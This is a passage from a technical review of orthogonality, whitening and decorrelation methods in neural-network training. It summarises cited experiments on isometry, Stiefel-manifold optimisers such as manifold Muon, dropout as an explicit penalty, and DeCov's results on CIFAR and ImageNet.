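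Isometry has its own argument for better generalisation. Jia, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Orthogonal Deep Neural Networks*, bound the difference between expected and training loss using the singular values of each weight matrix, which are the factors by which it stretches vectors along its main directions. A network of rectified linear units is linear within each of many small regions of input space. In such a region, Jia and colleagues limit how much the network can change the distance between a training example and a nearby test example. Stretching can separate examples of the same class, and shrinking can bring examples of different classes together. With probability at least $1-\nu$, the difference in loss is at most

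$$\max\{A(\gamma+\delta),\,\text{PE}(\delta)\}+M\sqrt{\frac{2^{k+1}\log(2)\,C^k}{\gamma^kN}+\frac{2\log(1/\nu)}{N}}$$

$$\delta=2b\,\max\left(\left|\prod_i\sigma^i_{\max}-1\right|,\left|\prod_i\sigma^i_{\min}-1\right|\right)$$

Here $\sigma^i_{\max}$ and $\sigma^i_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest non-zero singular values of layer $i$, $b$ is the maximum length of an input, and $N$ is the number of training examples. $\gamma$ is the diameter of the small regions, and $C$ and $k$ describe the extent and dimension of the input data. $M$ is the maximum loss, and $A$ limits how fast the loss changes with the network's output. $\text{PE}(\delta)$ is the largest difference in loss between nearby examples when the network changes their distance by at most $\delta$.

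The distortion $\delta$ is zero only if all the singular values within each layer are equal and their product across layers is 1. Orthonormal weights are the simplest way to meet both conditions. But the three-unit layer with two copies also has equal singular values, so the theorem is not a reason to remove the copies.

The bound also loosens quickly. If the largest singular value is 1.05 in every layer of a 20-layer network, the product of these values is 2.65 and $\delta$ is at least $3.3b$, which exceeds the greatest possible distance between two inputs, $2b$. Jia and colleagues allowed singular values between 0.67 and 1.5 in a 68-layer network, so the theorem can't explain that network's accuracy.

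Qi and colleagues tested isometry more directly. They removed batch normalisation and shortcut connections from a 34-layer ResNet, then tried to restore its ImageNet accuracy by making each layer closer to an isometry. They initialised the filters as the identity and applied the convolutional orthogonality penalty during training. They also replaced the rectified unit with $\max(y,b)$, which leaves more inputs unchanged. The threshold $b$ starts at −1 and is adjusted during training.

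| 34-layer network | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet | 73.29% |
| No normalisation or shortcuts | 63.09% |
| … with orthogonal filters | 46.83% |
| … with shifted units | 67.35% |
| … with orthogonal filters and shifted units | 70.45% |

With ordinary rectified units, the orthogonal filters lowered accuracy by 16 points. Qi and colleagues explain that the signal can fade exponentially from layer to layer in this case. Rectification removes, on average, half the squared length of a standard Gaussian signal, and orthogonal filters cannot amplify what remains. This loss could hide some benefit from lower redundancy, but isometry explains the results much better.

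Without normalisation, shortcuts or isometry, networks of 50 and 101 layers failed to train. With nearly isometric layers, the 101-layer network reached 70.38%. Qi and colleagues found that their networks still tended to overfit without batch normalisation, so they added dropout before the classifier as regularisation.

Batch normalisation rescales each unit separately, which is equivalent to multiplying each weight vector by a different number. The vectors stay at right angles, but the layer no longer preserves lengths. Jia and colleagues used a version that shares one scale across the layer, to keep layers close to isometry.

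### Whitening layers

Batch normalisation gives each unit zero mean and unit variance on the batch, but leaves the correlations between units unchanged. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Decorrelated Batch Normalization*, replace this step with full whitening:

$$\hat z=\Sigma^{-1/2}(z-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the batch mean and $\Sigma$ the batch covariance matrix, plus a small multiple of the identity for numerical stability. Gradients pass through the calculation of both. The method therefore decorrelates every batch from the start of training, whereas DeCov has to lower the covariances gradually and, as Huang and colleagues point out, often slows training down.

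Any rotation of whitened features is still white, so there are infinitely many ways to whiten a layer, and some make training fail. PCA whitening uses the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ as new axes, ordered by variance. Suppose two units have variance 1, with a covariance of 0.1 in one batch and −0.1 in the next. Their sum varies more than their difference in the first batch and less in the second, so the axes swap. An activation that deviates from the mean by $(1,1)$ becomes $(1.35,0)$ in the first batch and $(0,1.49)$ in the second. ZCA whitening rotates the result back to the original axes, which gives $(0.95,0.95)$ in the first batch and $(1.05,1.05)$ in the second.

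A four-layer network for MNIST digits did about as well as random guessing with PCA whitening. With ZCA whitening, it trained faster than with no whitening. Huang and colleagues also report that residual networks were consistently more accurate with ZCA whitening than with batch normalisation on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

Whitening is exact only on the training batch and only at the whitening layer's output. At test time, a running average of the whitening matrices replaces $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, so the features of new data are only approximately uncorrelated. The layer usually comes before the nonlinearity, which can make the features correlated again.

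Small batches cause the same rank problem as in DeCov, and whitening makes it worse by magnifying directions with little variance. Huang and colleagues therefore whiten features in smaller groups, which doesn't remove correlations between groups. With 512 features and a batch of 128, using groups of 16 also reduces the leading-order computation by a factor of about 128.

*Iterative Normalization* (2019) avoids calculating eigenvectors. It divides $\Sigma$ by its trace (the sum of the variances) to get $\Sigma_N$, starts with $P=I$, and repeats Newton's iteration:

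$$P\leftarrow\tfrac12\left(3P-P^3\Sigma_N\right)$$

Dividing $P$ by the square root of the trace then gives an approximation to $\Sigma^{-1/2}$. For two features with a correlation of 0.8, two steps reduce the correlation to 0.42 and five reduce it to 0.003. Directions with little variance take longest to converge, so stopping early magnifies their noise less but leaves more correlation.

The best form of whitening also depends on the task. *An Investigation into the Stochasticity of Batch Whitening* (2020) compares PCA and ZCA with Cholesky whitening, which decorrelates each feature from those before it. ZCA had improved on batch normalisation in classifiers but did poorly in generative adversarial networks, where Cholesky whitening did best. All three produce uncorrelated features, so correlation can't explain the differences. The paper attributes them to the randomness each method introduces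 from batch to batch.

### How whitening can hurt generalisation

Whitening can also remove information that a network needs. Wadia, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Whitening and Second Order Optimization Both Make Information in the Dataset Unusable*, study networks with a fully connected first layer whose random initial weight vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to these weight vectors. Wadia and colleagues prove that, given the training labels, the network's predictions depend on the inputs only through the matrix $K$ of inner products between examples.

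If there are at least as many input dimensions as examples, whitening the training and test data together turns $K$ into the identity, so every example is orthogonal to every other. A test image of a cat is then no more similar to the training images of cats than to those of dogs. Test accuracy in the experiments fell to chance. In practice, researchers compute the whitening matrix from training data alone, and the network can still generalise somewhat by interpolating between training examples.

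With more examples than dimensions, whitening removes only part of the information. Wadia and colleagues count how many numbers are enough to describe everything the network can use. Whitening cuts this count by about a third when there are twice as many examples as dimensions, but by only 3% for 50,000 CIFAR-10 images with 3,072 values each. Fully connected networks trained on whitened and original CIFAR-10 images still differed in performance by 20% at the largest dataset size.

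The speed of learning may explain why the harm persists. By time $t$, gradient descent on squared error removes a fraction $1-e^{-vt}$ of a linear model's initial weight error along a direction with variance $v$. At $t=1$, it has removed 83% of the error along a direction with variance 1.8 and 18% along one with variance 0.2. After whitening, both variances are 1 and both figures are 63%. If the low-variance direction contains mostly noise, stopping early keeps much of that noise out of a model trained on the original features, but not out of one trained on the whitened features. The same would apply to a linear probe fitted to whitened features by gradient descent with early stopping.

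The theorem implies that this damage comes from equalising the variances rather than from removing correlations. Rotating the inputs onto the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix also makes them uncorrelated, but it preserves every inner product between examples, so $K$ stays the same. DeCov does not constrain the variances, so it need not cause this damage. Whitening layers do equalise variances, but they act on features that the network can adapt during training. The accuracy gains reported by Huang and colleagues suggest that whitening inside a network is not generally harmful.

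Whitening can also make training much faster. On large datasets, fully connected networks with whitened inputs needed up to 100 times fewer epochs to reach a given training accuracy. Partial whitening may keep some of this benefit. For a linear model, using a second-order optimiser, which rescales gradients according to the curvature of the loss, is equivalent to whitening the inputs. Wadia and colleagues found that, on 10,240 CIFAR-10 images, a partly regularised second-order optimiser trained a convolutional network in fewer steps than gradient descent and reached a lower test loss.

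### Weights on the Stiefel manifold

The Stiefel manifold is the set of matrices $W$ with orthonormal columns, so $W^\top W=I$. If a layer has more units than inputs, the rows are orthonormal instead. A method that keeps $W$ on this manifold needs no penalty strength $\lambda$, because the constraint holds after every step.

Suppose a single weight vector of unit length is $w=(1,0)$ and its gradient is $(3,4)$. The part of the gradient along $w$ would change the vector's length, so the method removes it and leaves $(0,4)$. A step of length 0.1 in the opposite direction moves the weights to $(1,-0.1)$, which is slightly too long. Dividing by $\sqrt{1.01}$ restores unit length and gives about $(0.995,-0.0995)$. For a matrix $W$, the step $A$ must also preserve the right angles between columns to a first approximation, which requires $A^\top W+W^\top A=0$. A final correction then returns $W$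 to the manifold of matrices with orthonormal columns.

Exact constraints did not beat soft penalties in the tests of Jia and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 20-layer networks:

| Method | Error without shortcuts | Error of ResNet | Seconds per step, without shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 16.68% | 10.27% | 0.070 |
| Soft penalty | 10.39% | 8.91% | 0.093 |
| Stiefel constraint | 10.85% | 9.03% | 0.203 |
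| Periodic limits on singular values | 11.41% | 8.76% | 0.072 |

Jia and colleagues suggest that better solutions may lie slightly off the manifold. Their method, in the last row, allows these by moving the singular values back into a narrow range around 1 once per epoch. All the methods helped much more without shortcuts than in the ResNet. This fits the isometry explanation, since shortcuts already help signals and gradients pass through the network. But the ResNet also had less error to remove, which may explain some of the difference.

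### Muon and manifold Muon

Muon, an optimiser used to train large language models, orthogonalises the update to each weight matrix but does not constrain the weights themselves. If the gradient (usually averaged over recent steps) is $G=U\Sigma V^\top$, where $\Sigma$ now contains the singular values, Muon uses $UV^\top$ as the update direction, which sets every non-zero singular value to 1. As *Muon Is Theoretically Wrong For Convolutions, But Empirically Effective* (2026) explains, this amounts to projecting $G$ onto the Stiefel manifold, and Muon approximates this projection with a few matrix multiplications.

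Orthogonal updates don't add up to orthogonal weights. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices on the left are orthogonal, but their sum gives two units identical weight vectors. Muon's success is therefore not evidence for orthogonal weights.

Manifold Muon, described in Thinking Machines' September 2025 blog post *Modular Manifolds*, also constrains the weights. It chooses the step that lowers the loss most while staying tangent to the Stiefel manifold and stretching no input by more than the learning rate. In a three-epoch test on CIFAR-10, it had higher training and test accuracy than the standard optimiser AdamW. But it differs from AdamW in both its updates and its constraint, so the test does not show which one helped.

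Manifold Muon needs considerably more computation because each step solves a smaller optimisation problem. In *Infeasible Momentum Orthogonalized Methods for Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold* (2026), it took 2.99 times as long per epoch as a simpler constrained method. The paper's alternative took 1.13 times as long and reached similar accuracy.

In *Different Layers, Different Manifolds*, Yoshihara (2026) used manifold Muon to train a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters. Validation loss fell from 3.3855 with ordinary Muon to 3.3679 with Stiefel constraints on all the attention and feed-forward weights. It fell further, to 3.3544, when the feed-forward weight vectors still had to be orthogonal but could have any length. Giving the attention layers the same freedom made training unstable because their largest singular values grew rapidly. Yoshihara advises caution about the differences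 in loss, which are small and come from few training runs with shared settings.

A much larger study separates angles from lengths. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?*, trained models with 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters. Their baseline constraint keeps each weight vector's direction at unit length and learns a separate scale for it. Other versions add orthogonality within blocks of vectors. For the smallest model, with 40 training tokens per parameter, the results were:

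| Constraint on weight vectors | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary Muon) | 2.475 |
| Unit-length directions with learned scales | 2.462 |
| … and orthogonal in blocks of 8 | 2.463 |
| … and orthogonal in blocks of 32 | 2.467 |

Orthogonality added nothing to the gain from controlling lengths. The extra loss from blocks of 32 shrank from 0.005 in the smallest model to 0.001 in the largest, but these blocks never reliably lowered the loss. Manifold Muon did worse still. With blocks of 32, its loss exceeded that of the length-only version by 0.036 at 360 million parameters and by 0.028 at 1.3 billion. Hu and colleagues also tested Yoshihara's assignment of constraints to layers, though in blocks and with a different training recipe, and found no advantage over controlling lengths alone.

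One reason may be that nearby weight vectors were already almost orthogonal without an orthogonality constraint. In the length-only model, their average absolute cosine was 0.030, compared with 0.025 for random directions in 1,024 dimensions. Hu and colleagues did not test soft penalties, and their result concerns weights rather than features.

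## Feature penalties compared with dropout

Dropout and DeCov both reduce overfitting, but dropout spreads weight across duplicate features, while DeCov makes them less correlated. In the 2015 experiments by Cogswell and colleagues, DeCov gave higher test accuracy than dropout on CIFAR-10, but lower accuracy on CIFAR-100 and in most of the AlexNet comparisons. In a later comparison, DeCov beat dropout in 10 of 19 conditions.

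### Dropout as an explicit penalty

Take a linear model that predicts a target $y$ from features $h_1,\dots,h_d$ with weights $w_1,\dots,w_d$. During training, dropout multiplies each feature by a random number $\xi_j$, which is $1/p$ with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise. (Dividing by $p$ during training replaces the scaling of the weights at test time.) Each $\xi_j$ has a mean of 1 and a variance of $(1-p)/p$. The expected squared error is the squared error of the average prediction plus the variance of the prediction:

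$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(y-\sum_j \xi_jw_jh_j\Big)^2\right]=\Big(y-\sum_j w_jh_j\Big)^2+\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_j w_j^2h_j^2$$

The last term is the dropout penalty. The variance of a sum normally includes a covariance for every pair of terms, but dropout draws its noise independently for each feature, so these covariances are zero. The dropout penalty therefore has no cross terms, whereas DeCov has only cross terms.

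Wager, Wang and Liang (2013) note in *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* that, for linear regression, dropout is equivalent to an L2 penalty applied after scaling every feature to the same mean square.

Suppose $p=0.5$, the target is 2, and two identical features both output 2. Without dropout, the weights $(1,0)$ and $(0.5,0.5)$ both predict 2 exactly. With dropout, the weights $(1,0)$ predict either 4 or 0, so the squared error is always 4. The weights $(0.5,0.5)$ predict 4 a quarter of the time, 2 half the time and 0 a quarter of the time, so the average squared error is 2.

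More copies reduce the expected error further. If the target equals the feature $h$ and there are $k$ copies of it, the best total weight under dropout is $k/(k+1)$, split equally, and the remaining expected error is $h^2/(k+1)$. Going from one copy to nine reduces the shrinkage of the prediction from a half to a tenth, and the expected error from $h^2/2$ to $h^2/10$.

DeCov ignores the outgoing weights, so it penalises two copies of a feature for varying together however the next layer uses them. Unlike DeCov's penalty, the dropout penalty stays the same when a feature is halved and its outgoing weight is doubled, so it does not push activations to shrink.

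### Classifiers and deep networks

In logistic regression, the model gives each example $i$ a probability $q_i$ of belonging to one of two classes. Wager and colleagues show that dropout then adds approximately

$$\frac12\,\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_i\sum_j q_i(1-q_i)\,h_{ij}^2\,w_j^2$$

where $h_{ij}$ is feature $j$ on example $i$. The factor $q_i(1-q_i)$ is close to zero for confident predictions. A large weight therefore adds little to the penalty if its feature is usually zero and the predictions are confident whenever it isn't.

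Wager and colleagues tested this in a simulation with 50 useful features, each active 4% of the time, and 1,000 irrelevant features that were always active. The training set had 75 examples. On test examples with active useful features, accuracy was 73% with dropout and 66% with an L2 penalty. Over all test examples, it was 55% with dropout and 53% with the L2 penalty. They add that dropout rewards rare features only when these are "positively co-adapted with other features" and so allow confident predictions. This is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation that dropout works by preventing co-adaptation.

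Helmbold and Long (2015), in *On the Inductive Bias of Dropout*, show the limits of this approximation by studying the exact penalty for the logistic loss. If only one weight is non-zero, then however large it becomes, the penalty stays below $\ln 2\approx0.69$, the loss of a model that gives both classes a probability of one half. If two non-zero weights grow together, the penalty usually grows without limit. Dropout can therefore favour one very large weight over several moderate ones.

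Exact copies are an exception, because their contributions never conflict. Splitting a weight equally between two copies averages their noise, and averaging cannot raise the expected value of a convex loss (one whose graph never curves downwards). The logistic loss is convex, so dropout also favours sharing weight between copies under that loss. The same argument applies to dropout in the last hidden layer of a deep classifier, as long as the features stay fixed.

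In a real network the features change during training, so a further question is whether dropout encourages the network to create copies. In a linear network with one hidden layer and one output, it does. Let $a_j$ be the incoming weight vector of unit $j$ and $b_j$ its outgoing weight, so that the unit contributes $u_j=b_ja_j$ to the overall linear function. If the inputs have zero mean and are white, the average dropout penalty is

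$$\frac{1-p}{p}\sum_j\|u_j\|^2$$

Suppose two units have to add up to the function $(1,0)$, and $p=0.5$:

| Contributions of the two units | Dropout penalty | Covariance between the units |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ and $(0,0)$ | 1 | Zero |
| $(0.5,0.5)$ and $(0.5,-0.5)$ | 1 | Zero |
| $(0.5,0)$ and $(0.5,0)$ | 0.5 | Not zero |

The dropout penalty is lowest when both units compute the same feature, and this is the only option in the table that DeCov penalises.

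With several outputs, the network needs several different features, so its hidden units cannot all be copies of one another. *An ETF view of Dropout regularization* (2018) summarises a theorem by Mianjy and colleagues that, in this case, the product of the lengths of the incoming and outgoing weight vectors is the same for every hidden unit at the best solution. Dropout therefore prevents the network from relying much more on some units than on others, but the units can still differ.

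The same paper conjectures that, for one kind of autoencoder, the best weight vectors under dropout are spread evenly, with equal angles between them. Its experiment used an autoencoder with 75 inputs and 150 linear hidden units. Training to reduce the reconstruction error also reduced the largest cosine between weight vectors, although not to the theoretical minimum. A difference in tasks accounts for the apparent contradiction with the preference for copies. In this test, all 75 input directions mattered equally. If each direction had exactly two units, dropout would sometimes remove both and lose the direction. Evenly spread vectors overlap with many others, so they provide a more reliable backup.

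These exact results do not extend to dropout in the earlier layers of a nonlinear network, where the noise passes through further nonlinearities. Shen, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Dropout*, quote an approximate penalty for a single sigmoid unit, which again contains only squared weights times squared inputs. They say it does little to stop units in the same layer from co-adapting. In a nonlinear network with few units, using a unit to copy a useful feature also leaves one fewer to learn a new feature, and the penalty alone does not determine which use training favors.

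### Does dropout lower correlations?

Cogswell and colleagues found lower covariances with dropout in AlexNet as well as in their CIFAR-100 network. Choi and colleagues measured covariance and correlation in a seven-layer MNIST network, with different results. All its hidden layers used rectified units except the sixth, which was linear:

| Layer | Covariance without dropout | Covariance with dropout | Correlation without dropout | Correlation with dropout |
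|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| Fifth | 0.45 | 1.23 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| Sixth | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

Correlation rose in all three layers, but covariance fell only in the first. In the six-layer network that Choi and colleagues also tested, covariance fell in the fifth layer because activations shrank. Here the average activation in the fifth layer fell only from 2.22 to 2.19, and covariance nearly tripled.

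Part of the disagreement with Cogswell and colleagues comes from what each group measured. Choi and colleagues averaged the covariances with their signs, so negative values could cancel positive ones. Cogswell and colleagues used the sum of squares, to which negative covariances also add. Choi and colleagues also left out activations of zero, which can change the result completely. For example, suppose two units give these activations:

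| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Unit 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |

The two features have a correlation of −0.6 over all four inputs, but 1 on the two inputs where both are active. Dropout raised the share of zeros in the fifth layer from 32% to 53%, so Choi and colleagues' figures for dropout exclude more than half of the activations.

They also report the stable rank of the covariance matrix, which is the sum of its squared eigenvalues divided by the largest squared eigenvalue. It is 1 when all features vary along a single direction, and higher when the variation is spread more evenly. It does not depend on the overall scale of the activations, and in rectified layers it includes the zeros. These are the figures for the fifth layer of the six-layer network:

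| | Average activation | Correlation | Stable rank | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 4.93 | 0.27 | 2.41 | 2.85% |
| Dropout | 2.72 | 0.42 | 2.75 | 2.70% |
| DeCov | 0.50 | 0.19 | 7.12 | 2.50% |

Dropout changed the stable rank only slightly, while DeCov nearly tripled it. In the seven-layer network, the stable rank of the fifth layer was 2.19 with dropout and 2.27 without it, and dropout raised that of the first layer from 2.22 to 3.50. DeCov therefore spread the variation over more directions, as well as shrinking the activations by a factor of ten. There is little sign that dropout spread the variation in the upper layers.

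All these figures come from the 2018 version of the paper. A revised version has a different title, *Statistical Characteristics of Deep Representations* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021), so citations of the two versions may refer to different results.

Shen and colleagues describe one way in which dropout can make units vary together. When dropout removes an input, every unit in the next layer that uses this input changes at once. If units $i$ and $j$ give input $k$ the weights $w_{ik}$ and $w_{jk}$, and dropout keeps each input $h_k$ with probability 0.5 without rescaling it, the noise adds a covariance of

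$$\frac14\sum_k w_{ik}w_{jk}h_k^2$$

This noise is absent when dropout is switched off at test time, so it cannot directly explain correlations measured on test data. Shen and colleagues argue that continuous noise works better than ordinary dropout partly because it causes less covariance. But their Gaussian noise worked best at variances between 1/5 and 1/3. That range includes ordinary dropout's variance of 1/4, so lower covariance does not explain their results well.

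Pictures of the learned features are also hard to interpret, because they can depend on the initial weights. Cogswell and colleagues repeated the autoencoder experiment of Srivastava and colleagues and added a version with DeCov, whose features looked clearly different from those learned with dropout. However, the features of the unregularised network looked like noise with one common initialisation, as in the original experiment, but showed faint outlines of digits when the network started from much smaller random weights.

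### DeCov on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

For both CIFAR datasets, Cogswell and colleagues used a small network with three convolutional layers, followed by a fully connected layer of 64 units and an output layer. They applied DeCov to the 64 units. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over four runs:

| | CIFAR-10 training accuracy | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | CIFAR-100 training accuracy | CIFAR-100 test accuracy |
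|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100.0% | 75.24% | 99.77% | 38.52% |
| Dropout | 99.10% | 77.45% | 87.35% | 43.55% |
| DeCov | 88.78% | 79.72% | 77.92% | 40.34% |
| Both | 87.78% | 79.75% | 72.53% | 45.10% |

On CIFAR-10, DeCov improved test accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, about twice as much as dropout did, and adding dropout to DeCov made almost no difference. On CIFAR-100, dropout alone scored 3.2 points higher than DeCov alone, but combining them gave the highest accuracy. The best weight decay setting reached 75.29% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as no regularisation, so DeCov did more than an ordinary L2 penalty.

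The abstract of the paper says that DeCov "always reduces overfitting", as measured by the generalisation gap. Most of that reduction came from lower training accuracy:

| | Reduction in gap (percentage points) | From lower training accuracy | From higher test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 3.1 | 0.9 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10, DeCov | 15.7 | 11.2 | 4.5 |
| CIFAR-100, dropout | 17.4 | 12.4 | 5.0 |
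| CIFAR-100, DeCov | 23.7 | 21.9 | 1.8 |

On CIFAR-100, DeCov had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than dropout, but its test accuracy was also lower. A network that memorises less will usually have lower training accuracy, so a fall in training accuracy is not a fault in itself.

Cogswell and colleagues found cleaner evidence for DeCov in a larger CIFAR-10 network, which had a second fully connected layer and twice as many filters and units. Test accuracy was 77.38% with neither method, 79.93% with dropout, 81.63% with DeCov and 81.68% with both. DeCov lowered training accuracy by less than 2 points, so the gap between training and test accuracy shrank mostly because test accuracy improved.

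However, the comparison with dropout was uneven, because Cogswell and colleagues chose the strength of DeCov by grid search but fixed the dropout rate at 0.5. The smaller CIFAR-10 network still reached 99.1% training accuracy with dropout, so this setting did little to stop it memorising the training images. A higher rate, or dropout in more layers, might have reduced the difference.

It is also unclear whether DeCov helped the smaller network by removing redundancy. Its 64-unit layer had no nonlinearity, so the Identical Output Network theorem applies. Rotating the 64 features onto the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix, and rotating the next layer's weights to match, removes all the covariances without changing the network's output or its sum of squared weights. With exact covariances, DeCov would therefore not change which functions give the lowest total loss, even with weight decay.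 Its benefit must come either from its effect on the course of training or from the sampling noise in each batch, which pushes the variances down.

### DeCov on ImageNet

Cogswell and colleagues also trained AlexNet on ImageNet, with DeCov on its two large fully connected layers. They used five image sizes, from 128×128 to 256×256 pixels. Larger images give the network more weights to fit, and the first fully connected layer grows from about 4 million weights at the smallest size to about 38 million at the largest. At each size, they tuned DeCov separately with and without dropout.

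Dropout alone usually had the best validation accuracy, slightly ahead of dropout and DeCov combined. It was about two points ahead of DeCov alone at the larger sizes and level with it at the smallest. DeCov still greatly reduced overfitting, cutting the gap at the smallest size from 59.35 to 14.7 points, but dropout reduced it further. This result should count most for large networks of that period. The fixed dropout rate cannot explain dropout's advantage, because tuning the rate could only have helped dropout.

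The other ImageNet test used Network in Network, a convolutional network without large fully connected layers, which overfits much less:

| | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 71.68% | 58.67% |
| Dropout | 71.32% | 58.95% |
| DeCov | 68.33% | 58.85% |
| Both | 68.28% | 59.08% |

DeCov reduced the gap by 3.5 points, but validation accuracy rose by only 0.18 points. In this network, the penalty acted on the 1,000 averaged feature maps, one per class, that feed directly into the final probabilities. It therefore penalised covariances between the class scores, which would rise together for similar classes such as two breeds of dog. No later layer could compensate for smaller scores, so shrinking them would also make the network less confident.

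When Cogswell and colleagues used DeCov to fine-tune versions of AlexNet and Network in Network trained with dropout, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. They found similar results when fine-tuning for attribute classification and object detection. They suggest that DeCov may work against the features learned with dropout. This would make sense if dropout had created useful copies of features that DeCov then pushed apart. But the CIFAR-100 network did best when it trained with both methods from the start, so they do not always conflict. Another possible reason is that trained networks have little to gain from a new regulariser.

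### Twelve regularisers compared

Choi and colleagues compared DeCov and dropout with nine other regularisers and an unregularised baseline, which they count as the twelfth. They used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and varied the amount of training data, the layer width, the optimiser and the number of classes, for 19 conditions in total. They chose the strength of each penalty from six values using validation data, and averaged the test errors over five runs. Some of the results were:

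| Condition | Baseline | Dropout | DeCov | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 50,000 examples | 2.85% | 2.70% | 2.50% | 2.65% |
| MNIST, 1,000 examples | 11.41% | 10.29% | 11.63% | 14.42% |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 examples | 26.64% | 26.38% | 24.96% | 21.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 1,000 examples | 56.07% | 56.11% | 57.40% | 53.90% |
| CIFAR-10, momentum optimiser | 25.78% | 25.95% | 26.72% | 25.01% |
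| CIFAR-100, 50,000 examples | 61.26% | 63.88% | 59.88% | 57.68% |
| CIFAR-100, 5,000 examples | 82.21% | 81.68% | 82.47% | 81.85% |

DeCov had a lower average error than dropout in 10 of the 19 conditions, and a lower error than the baseline in 10.

DeCov did worse than both dropout and the baseline in all six conditions with only 1,000 or 5,000 training examples. Several of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs, but all six go the same way. Overfitting is usually worst when data are scarce, so a method that works by reducing overfitting should help most in these conditions.

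Dropout was a weak baseline in some of these tests. On the full CIFAR-100 dataset it raised the error by 2.6 points, whereas Cogswell and colleagues found that it improved accuracy by 5 points on the same dataset. Choi and colleagues applied each regulariser to a single hidden layer and searched over penalty strengths, which dropout does not have.

Results for the other penalties are better evidence of whether redundancy matters. The variance penalty ignores covariances, yet it had a lower error than DeCov in 15 of the 19 conditions. Choi and colleagues also designed a penalty that lowers the stable rank, making features more redundant. In the six-layer MNIST network, it reduced the stable rank to 1.00 and raised the correlation to 0.90, but the error was 2.81%, close to the baseline's 2.85%. On CIFAR-10 with the momentum optimiser, it had the lowest error of all, at 23.92%, but in a narrow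 CIFAR-100 network it raised the error from 62.41% to 68.54%. If both increasing and decreasing redundancy can lower the error, the penalties' effect on redundancy is probably not the main reason they work.

Choi and colleagues suggest another explanation, based on how much information the hidden layer keeps about the input. In the MNIST network, their lower-bound and upper-bound estimates of this information had correlations of 0.84 and 0.78 with the generalisation error. Regularisers might then help by making the network discard irrelevant details. But these are correlations across twelve versions of one network, so they don't show that discarding information caused the improvement.

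### Weight penalties combined with dropout

Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether OrthoReg still helps when a network already uses dropout. They trained a small MNIST network with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 512 units. The dropout rate was 0.5. They also tried an initialisation called LSUV, which starts from orthonormal weights and rescales them so that each layer's outputs have unit variance:

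| OrthoReg applied to | Plain network | With dropout | With LSUV initialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No layers | 0.92% | 0.70% | 0.86% |
| Convolutional layers | 0.75% | 0.69% | 0.83% |
| All layers | 0.75% | 0.66% | 0.79% |

On MNIST, OrthoReg reduced the test error by 0.17 percentage points without dropout but by only 0.04 with it. The smaller gain amounts to four of the 10,000 test images, and the reported uncertainty for the combination was 0.03 points. Rodríguez and colleagues think the gains overlap because dropout and OrthoReg both reduce redundancy. But any two methods that reduce overfitting could overlap this way, since each leaves less error for the other to remove.

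*An ETF view of Dropout regularization* reports larger gains from a different weight penalty. It penalises the entry of the Gram matrix that is furthest from the value it would have if the weight vectors were evenly spread. In layers with more inputs than units, this pushes the vectors towards right angles. The paper applied the penalty and dropout to fully connected layers, without any other regularisation, and found these accuracies:

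| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 88.36% | 84.41% | 39.92% |
| Dropout | 90.16% | 86.16% | 48.35% |
| Weight penalty | 90.89% | 86.14% | 44.21% |
| Both | 91.91% | 86.94% | 49.78% |

Fashion-MNIST contains small images of clothing, and Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of photographs. The weight penalty did about as well as dropout on the two easier datasets and clearly worse on Tiny ImageNet. Adding it to dropout improved accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points on all three datasets.

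The pattern was similar for recurrent networks that predict the next word in the Penn Treebank, a collection of about a million words of text. The measure was perplexity, which is lower when the model gives the correct words higher probabilities. In the larger of two models, it was 122.9 with neither method, 112.0 with the weight penalty, 83.1 with dropout and 81.6 with both, so most of the improvement came from dropout.

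These experiments support adding a weight penalty to dropout rather than replacing dropout with it. But the combination had a tuning advantage, because the penalty strength was chosen by cross-validation while the image networks used a standard dropout rate of 0.5. A better dropout rate alone might have produced some of the extra accuracy. According to the paper, the penalty also slowed training much more than dropout did.

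## Tests on deeper networks

Residual networks are normally trained with batch normalisation, weight decay and augmentation (random crops and mirror images of the training pictures). These already reduce overfitting, so a decorrelation penalty has less of it to remove. Researchers who proposed weight penalties report that the penalties cut residual networks' error on CIFAR-100 by up to 2.3 percentage points. Others who tested the same penalties found smaller gains or none. Feature penalties helped most when some of the training labels were wrong.

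### SRIP and the other orthogonality penalties

Bansal and colleagues compared their penalties on three networks. ResNet-110 is deep and narrow, Wide ResNet 28-10 has 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels, and ResNeXt builds its blocks from parallel branches. All three contain batch normalisation. Apart from weight decay, the training settings came from the original networks, including augmentation, but the paper doesn't state whether the Wide ResNet used dropout. The test errors, in per cent, were:

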